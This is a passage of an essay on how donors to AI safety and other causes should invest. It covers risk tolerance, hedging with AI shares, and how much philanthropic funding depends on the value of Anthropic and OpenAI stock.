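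Simnegar agreed that secrecy would be an awful norm and that donors shouldn't follow the logic all the way. But a donor who ignores the logic while others follow it will have less say over how the total is divided. When donors disagree about facts, openly discussing the reasons for each split is a better remedy. If well-informed funders give late work little money, that is some evidence that late work is less valuable than the donor thought, so the donor should revise its own ideal split before trying to correct theirs.

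Partial deference won't usually change what a small donor does. Suppose the world is at the 56–44 split, but a donor believes the chance of early arrival is 63% rather than the others' 30%. The donor's next dollar then does about four times as much good in early work as in late work. If the donor moves halfway towards the others' forecast, it still does about twice as much good in early work, so the whole gift should still go there. Deferring matters if the donor has found an unusually good late project, which would now need to be only a little more than twice as good as ordinary late work to be the better choice.

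Large funders sometimes leave an area unfunded for reasons unrelated to its value. Good Ventures has stopped funding several areas, including work on wild animals and digital minds. The reader who proposed the 100 managers thought it was picking its battles rather than judging that those areas deserved less money. Moskovitz has said he favours others funding them. A small donor who funds these areas overrides nobody's judgement and has little reason to expect their money to displace other funding.

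## When the funder's own investments depend on AI

A foundation that gives its money away over twenty years invests most of it in the meantime. Portfolio theory applies literally to that money, because shares and bonds have the variances and correlations that Markowitz described. But a funder values money only for the good it will do, which depends on when AI arrives and how much other funders have left to spend.

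### Should a small donor gamble?

In 2012, Carl Shulman gave an early version of the argument that a small donor should be almost risk-neutral and choose the investments with the highest expected return. A small donor to malaria nets, for example, barely changes the total spent on nets, so twice the money does about twice the good.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a flaw in this argument in 2013. People who become 50% richer tend to give about 50% more to charity. If markets do 10% better than expected, any cause should therefore have about 10% more to spend, whether it has one donor or a million. Investors' fortunes also tend to move together, because two people with different risky holdings can both lower their risk by swapping half of them. So when one donor does well in the stock market, other donors usually have too, and an extra dollar does less good.

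Suppose a small donor chooses between cash, which keeps its value, and shares, which are equally likely to double or halve. The shares are worth 1.25 times as much on average, so they do 25% more good than cash if other donors' spending stays the same. If other donors hold only shares, their spending doubles or halves too. At a curvature of 1, each dollar spent then does half as much good after a boom and twice as much after a crash. On average, a dollar put in shares does 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of good, and a dollar kept in cash does 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 units. The best choice switches from all shares to all cash, even though the donor is still small.

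The answer depends on curvature. In this example, cash and shares are equally good at a curvature of 0.5. At 0.375, the estimate for global health, shares do about 6% more good. Christiano still favoured risky investments. He thought returns to most causes diminish more slowly than logarithmically, and shares had historically earned enough to justify the risk even for a donor with logarithmic returns. He also suspected that other altruists invest as cautiously as everyone else, in which case a small donor should hold only shares and leave the bonds to them.

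The economist Philip Trammell extended the correction after FTX collapsed. He imagines someone who divides a $1 billion fortune equally among 1,000 managers and wants 60% of it in shares and 40% in bonds. If 999 of the managers hold that mix, the last one should too. Managing only a thousandth of the money gives her no reason to buy only shares, because her shares will rise and fall with everyone else's.

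A donor's size does matter for idiosyncratic risk, which affects one investment and not the whole market. A small donor offered a coin-toss bet at slightly better than fair odds should stake everything she has. Losing would not make other donors poorer, so the value of a dollar to the cause would hardly change. A funder who provides most of a cause's money should stake only a small fraction of it on the same bet.

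### Offsetting the risks that other donors carry

Start-ups are the main source of such bets. A founder can't easily sell most of a young company, because buyers would suspect that she knew something bad about it or would stop working hard after the sale. Founders therefore need a higher expected return to make up for the risk of having so much of their wealth in one company. A small donor has less reason to mind that risk, so she should be unusually willing to start a company.

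But start-ups also carry market-wide risk. In Trammell's illustration, they respond to the market twice as strongly as ordinary shares do. If a cause's donors should together hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, having 30% of their combined money in start-ups and the rest in bonds gives them about the same market-wide risk, so donors without a start-up should hold only bonds. If the donors depend on a few companies instead of hundreds, the companies' individual risks don't cancel out, so other donors should also look for investments that do well when those companies do badly. In 2022, FTX collapsed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and Meta and Asana, the two companies Moskovitz co-founded, lost most of their value.

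Advocates of riskier investing usually rely on a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. It puts the best share of a fortune to hold in risky assets at

(μ − r)/(ησ²)

where μ is their expected return, r the return on a safe asset, σ the standard deviation and η the curvature. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a standard deviation of 16%, an investor with a curvature of 3 should hold 65% in shares. At a curvature of 1 the figure is 195%, so the investor should borrow nearly as much as they own and invest that too.

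Trammell objects that the formula omits good reasons for caution, which may apply to philanthropists as well as households. For example, people get used to a level of spending and suffer when they have to cut it. A charity that has hired staff suffers similarly when a donor's fortune halves. Funding for a cause also varies as donors join or leave, and risky investments add to that uncertainty.

Some readers of his essay, *Against much financial risk tolerance*, were unconvinced. One argued that returns to philanthropy diminish more slowly than returns to a person's own spending, because there is always another person to help. The critic also said that needs in poor countries often result from natural disasters and have little to do with share prices, so a crash in American shares need not make a dollar much more useful to a malaria charity. Bonds aren't always safe either, the critic noted,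 since US government bonds lost about 13% in 2022.

Trammell replied that he was arguing for less risk than effective altruists usually recommend, and that donors who weigh the considerations differently might still accept a lot of it. The critic's case is fairly strong for global health but much weaker for AI. When asked about other causes, the critic thought the point about diminishing returns probably still held, but didn't claim to have shown it. Donors who work on AI risk often hold AI shares, so their spending can fall at the same time, even if the need for it is unrelated to the stock market.

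### Having more money when it does more good

The good a funder will do equals the money it ends up with multiplied by the good each dollar does. On average, that is

expected return × expected good per dollar + covariance of the two

The covariance raises or lowers the value of investments even if their expected return stays the same, as it did for a small funder's grants. Mission-correlated investing means accepting a lower expected return, if necessary, for a higher covariance.

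Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist who studied foundation endowments, proved in 2019 that a foundation opposed to a harmful industry should invest more in it than a pure profit-seeker would, if the foundation's money does more good when the industry grows. The investment gives the foundation more money when it has more harm to prevent.

Hauke Hillebrandt gives an example with a $1 million climate endowment. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000. Oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, and he treats the two cases as equally likely. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. On average, the oil shares earn only $35,000 but buy 3,050 years of healthy life, compared with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio.

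Hillebrandt suggested that donors worried about AI could hold technology shares for the same reason. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and the donors would have more to spend on safety. He also warned that money might become less useful again once a danger has grown too large to stop. A reader added that it is often unclear whether a harmful company's shares will rise or fall when work against the harm becomes more cost-effective, in which case a donor can't know whether to buy or sell.

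Buying the shares may also help the company, though the effect is probably small for large listed companies. *When to diversify?* (Harris and Dickens, 2022) cites an estimate that each dollar invested makes the average listed American company about three cents larger, and the largest companies less than that. The conflict of interest is a more serious worry. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares would lose money if governments slowed AI down, and might be reluctant to fund people who call for a slowdown.

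### An estimate from 2022 and what has changed

How much should a donor give up for this covariance? Dickens tried to work it out for AI in 2022. In his model, the good a dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress, and the best share of a portfolio to put into the hedge is

ρσ₁/(ησ₂)

where σ₁ is the volatility of AI progress, σ₂ that of the investment, and ρ the correlation between them. (Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly growth.) This is the wheat farmer's hedge ratio divided by curvature, because a funder with high curvature is less willing to take on the extra risk that the hedge adds to its own wealth. The formula is for an investment that is uncorrelated with the rest of the portfolio, such as AI shares combined with an equal bet against the whole market.

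Nobody can measure the volatility of AI progress directly, so Dickens used three substitutes. The revenue of an average American industry had a volatility of 18–20%, and scores on machine-learning tests had a volatility of about 15%. The third substitute was one divided by the number of years until AI was expected, based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, and it had a volatility of 4–9%.

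He found only weak correlations between possible hedges and what they were supposed to track. An industry's revenue had a correlation of about 0.2 with its share prices, and close to zero after he subtracted the market's overall movement. Semiconductor shares tracked test scores barely better than the American market did. He concluded that a simple basket of AI shares would have a correlation of 0.3 at best, and that a carefully chosen one might reach 0.5.

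With a correlation of 0.3, a volatility of 15% for AI progress and 20% for the investment, and a curvature of 2, the formula gives a hedge of 11% of the portfolio. With a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 4% for AI progress, and with the other inputs unchanged, the hedge is only 2%.

Dickens also asked which change a donor should make first, and found that borrowing to invest in an ordinary diversified portfolio usually beat the hedge. He assumed a 5% return and 9% volatility for a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds, a 7% return and 25% volatility for AI shares, and a borrowing cost of 2%. A donor willing to accept 30% volatility could borrow to earn about 12% on the diversified portfolio, but only 8% on AI shares. To justify the lower return, the hedge needed a correlation of at least 0.25 if the volatility of AI progress was 20%, and 0.5 if it was 10%. In every plausible case,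 the hedge did worse than a portfolio of shares chosen for low prices and recent gains, which he expected to earn more. He thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not make the hedge their next step.

These estimates are now mostly out of date, because forecasts have moved far more than 4–9% a year. One divided by the years remaining roughly triples between the middle of Hassabis's December 2025 range and the middle of his current one. He is only one forecaster, but 4% now looks much too low.

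Interest rates matter too. Borrowing at 5% adds nothing to a portfolio that returns 5%, although expected returns tend to rise with interest rates. Dickens found that donors who can't borrow should usually prefer the hedge.

Donors also have better investments to choose from than they did in 2022. Back then, AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google, and the funds that specialised in AI shares were too new to study. Since 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic, whose whole business is AI. But a single company's shares may track AI progress poorly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Anthropic has warned that cheaper models, which anyone can download and adapt, could force it to lower its prices. Such models could speed up AI while making Anthropic less valuable. Its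 shares also missed a rally in AI-related companies on 23 November. A few days of trading can't establish how closely the shares correlate with AI progress, but they give no reason to assume a high correlation.

Donors who ignored the model and held AI shares have done very well since 2022. That doesn't refute Dickens's argument about hedging, because he said at the time that the best reason to hold AI shares might be a belief that the market was underestimating AI. A donor with that belief would buy the shares for their higher expected return, even if money did the same amount of good no matter when AI arrived.

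### AI shares in the running example

The running example can show when the hedge works. AI has a 30% chance of arriving early. A dollar does 3 units of good if AI arrives early and 1 unit if it arrives late. The donor invests now and makes grants once the arrival date is clearer. AI shares double in value if AI arrives early and halve if it arrives late, while a safe asset keeps its value.

The shares return 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, a loss of 5%. But with the shares, the donor does 0.3 × 3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.15 units of good on average, which is 34% more than the 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.60 units with the safe asset.

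With a 30% chance of early arrival, AI shares beat the safe asset if a dollar does at least 1.17 times as much good when AI is early as when it is late. With Ord's 1 in 5 chance, a dollar has to do at least twice as much good. The choice therefore depends on the leverage of early work, which is disputed. If MacAskill and Taylor are right that money is hard to use quickly, a dollar could do less good when AI is early, and the donor should keep the safe asset.

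So far we have assumed that other donors spend the same amount whether AI arrives early or late. If they hold AI shares, they will have more money when AI arrives early and less when it arrives late. The table shows how much more or less good a small donor does by holding AI shares instead of the safe asset.

| Share of other donors' money in AI shares | Curvature 0.375 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
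|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +34% | +34% | +34% |
| 50% | +25% | +9% | −14% |
| 100% | +15% | −14% | −39% |

At a curvature of 1, the small donor should switch to the safe asset once other donors have more than 69% of their money in AI shares. Since 69% is also the best holding for all the donors together, the small donor is again moving the total toward that level. The figure depends heavily on how much more good a dollar does when AI is early. It falls to 38% if a dollar does only twice as much good then, and to zero if a dollar does the same good whether or not AI is early.

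Harris and Dickens reached a similar view about when diversification matters more. They express the covariance between an investment's return and the good a dollar does as a "mission-correlated return", which a donor can add to the ordinary expected return. It equals the two volatilities multiplied by each other and by the correlation. With volatilities of 25% for AI shares and 15% for the good a dollar does, and a correlation of 0.3, it adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to the shares' expected return.

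Holding what other donors hold can cost much more. Suppose 30% of all donors' money is in one company's shares, which have a volatility of 60%, and the rest is steady. With logarithmic returns, a donor who buys the same shares has a mission-correlated return of about −0.3 × 60% × 60%, or −11 percentage points a year. Harris and Dickens therefore advise most donors to choose investments as uncorrelated as reasonably possible with the effective altruism community's combined holdings. They make an exception for a donor devoted to one narrow cause who finds an investment that closely tracks it.

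### How much funding rests on AI companies

Since they wrote that, AI companies have become a far larger part of what donors own. Anthropic's stock market listing, one of the two behind Ransohoff's $370 billion estimate, has now gone ahead at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

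None of this money is guaranteed. The founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. A TechCrunch estimate it cites puts all the promised giving by Anthropic and its staff at about $156 billion, less than the sum of the two figures above. The fund may also receive extra shares if Anthropic's valuation passes certain levels, which would tie charitable funding even more closely to the company's success.

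The promised sums have already changed greatly in value. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, just under the offer price of $83, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and about $102 billion at the low. The difference is about 27 times what philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

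Existing funders have some of the same exposure. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the philanthropic money expected for AI safety this year. The share that depends on AI companies is unknown, because Moskovitz and Tuna have other wealth and no published figure shows how much of it is in AI.

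A tenth of what Anthropic's founders have promised and its new fund is due to receive, taken together, is about $19 billion, or ten years of AI safety philanthropy at this year's rate. If that much went to catastrophic risk, AI shares could easily make up more than 69% of the field's wealth. A donor who doesn't own any probably shouldn't buy them as a hedge, unless returns diminish slowly or early work has much more than three times the leverage of late work.

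Lewars (2026), in *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, makes the same case to people who already own AI shares. When Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares in April, so many kept theirs that buyers couldn't get all the shares they wanted. Holding on paid off, but Lewars points out that chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July. He also cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and 4% of the companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. Anthropic is much larger than a typical company in that study, so the comparison exaggerates the chance of losing everything, but a large company's shares can still lose half their value.

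### Does the money arrive when it is needed?

The example assumes that the shares double in time for the donor to spend the gain. If the donor has to make grants before the shares rise, each dollar in AI shares is worth $1 when AI is early and 50 cents when it is late, so the safe asset does at least as well in both cases. Hedging therefore depends on investors recognising that AI is coming while there is still time for grants to help.

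That gap may not exist for the earliest timelines. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher that year. New donors would also need months to choose grants, and the organisations they fund would need longer to hire.

Funders who already have money to spend could cover this period, and the Anthropic donors could replace that money later. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving may grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to the expected new wealth. This moves money towards early work when it is most useful. But if Anthropic's shares collapse before its staff give, the existing funders will have spent the reserves that late work might need.

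*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to crash. For example, a serious accident might lead governments to shut down the most capable systems. Money for policy work would then be unusually valuable, but donors who held AI shares would have lost much of their money.

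The same post gives the usual counterargument that AI shares would most likely fall because AI had turned out less powerful than investors hoped. Donors would then be poorer when the danger was less urgent. The post responds by citing technical evidence of progress. That evidence makes a disappointing decade less likely, but it doesn't show that shares would crash if AI went badly. Shares also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. The Straits Times links Anthropic's fall in November partly to a wider sell-off in technology shares, and says that rising interest rates could make computing infrastructure more expensive.

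Extinction itself doesn't affect the choice, because no investment is worth anything afterwards. The choice depends on the period when a catastrophe is still avoidable. Suppose AI shares halve in some of the early cases too, and a dollar still does 3 units of good there. If other donors hold no AI shares, the safe asset becomes better once the shares halve in more than 41% of early cases. If other donors have half their money in AI shares and the curvature is 1, a crash in one early case out of nine is enough, because the other donors' losses make the remaining dollars more valuable. So when many donors hold the same shares, a fairly small chance of such a crash can outweigh the benefit of holding them as a hedge.

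The problem is simpler for late work, because AI shares in the example lose half their value if AI arrives late. A foundation that had promised to fund a doctoral programme into the 2040s and invested the money in AI shares would lose half of it in the scenario the programme was meant for. It should keep that money in other assets, even if it holds some AI shares to pay for early work.
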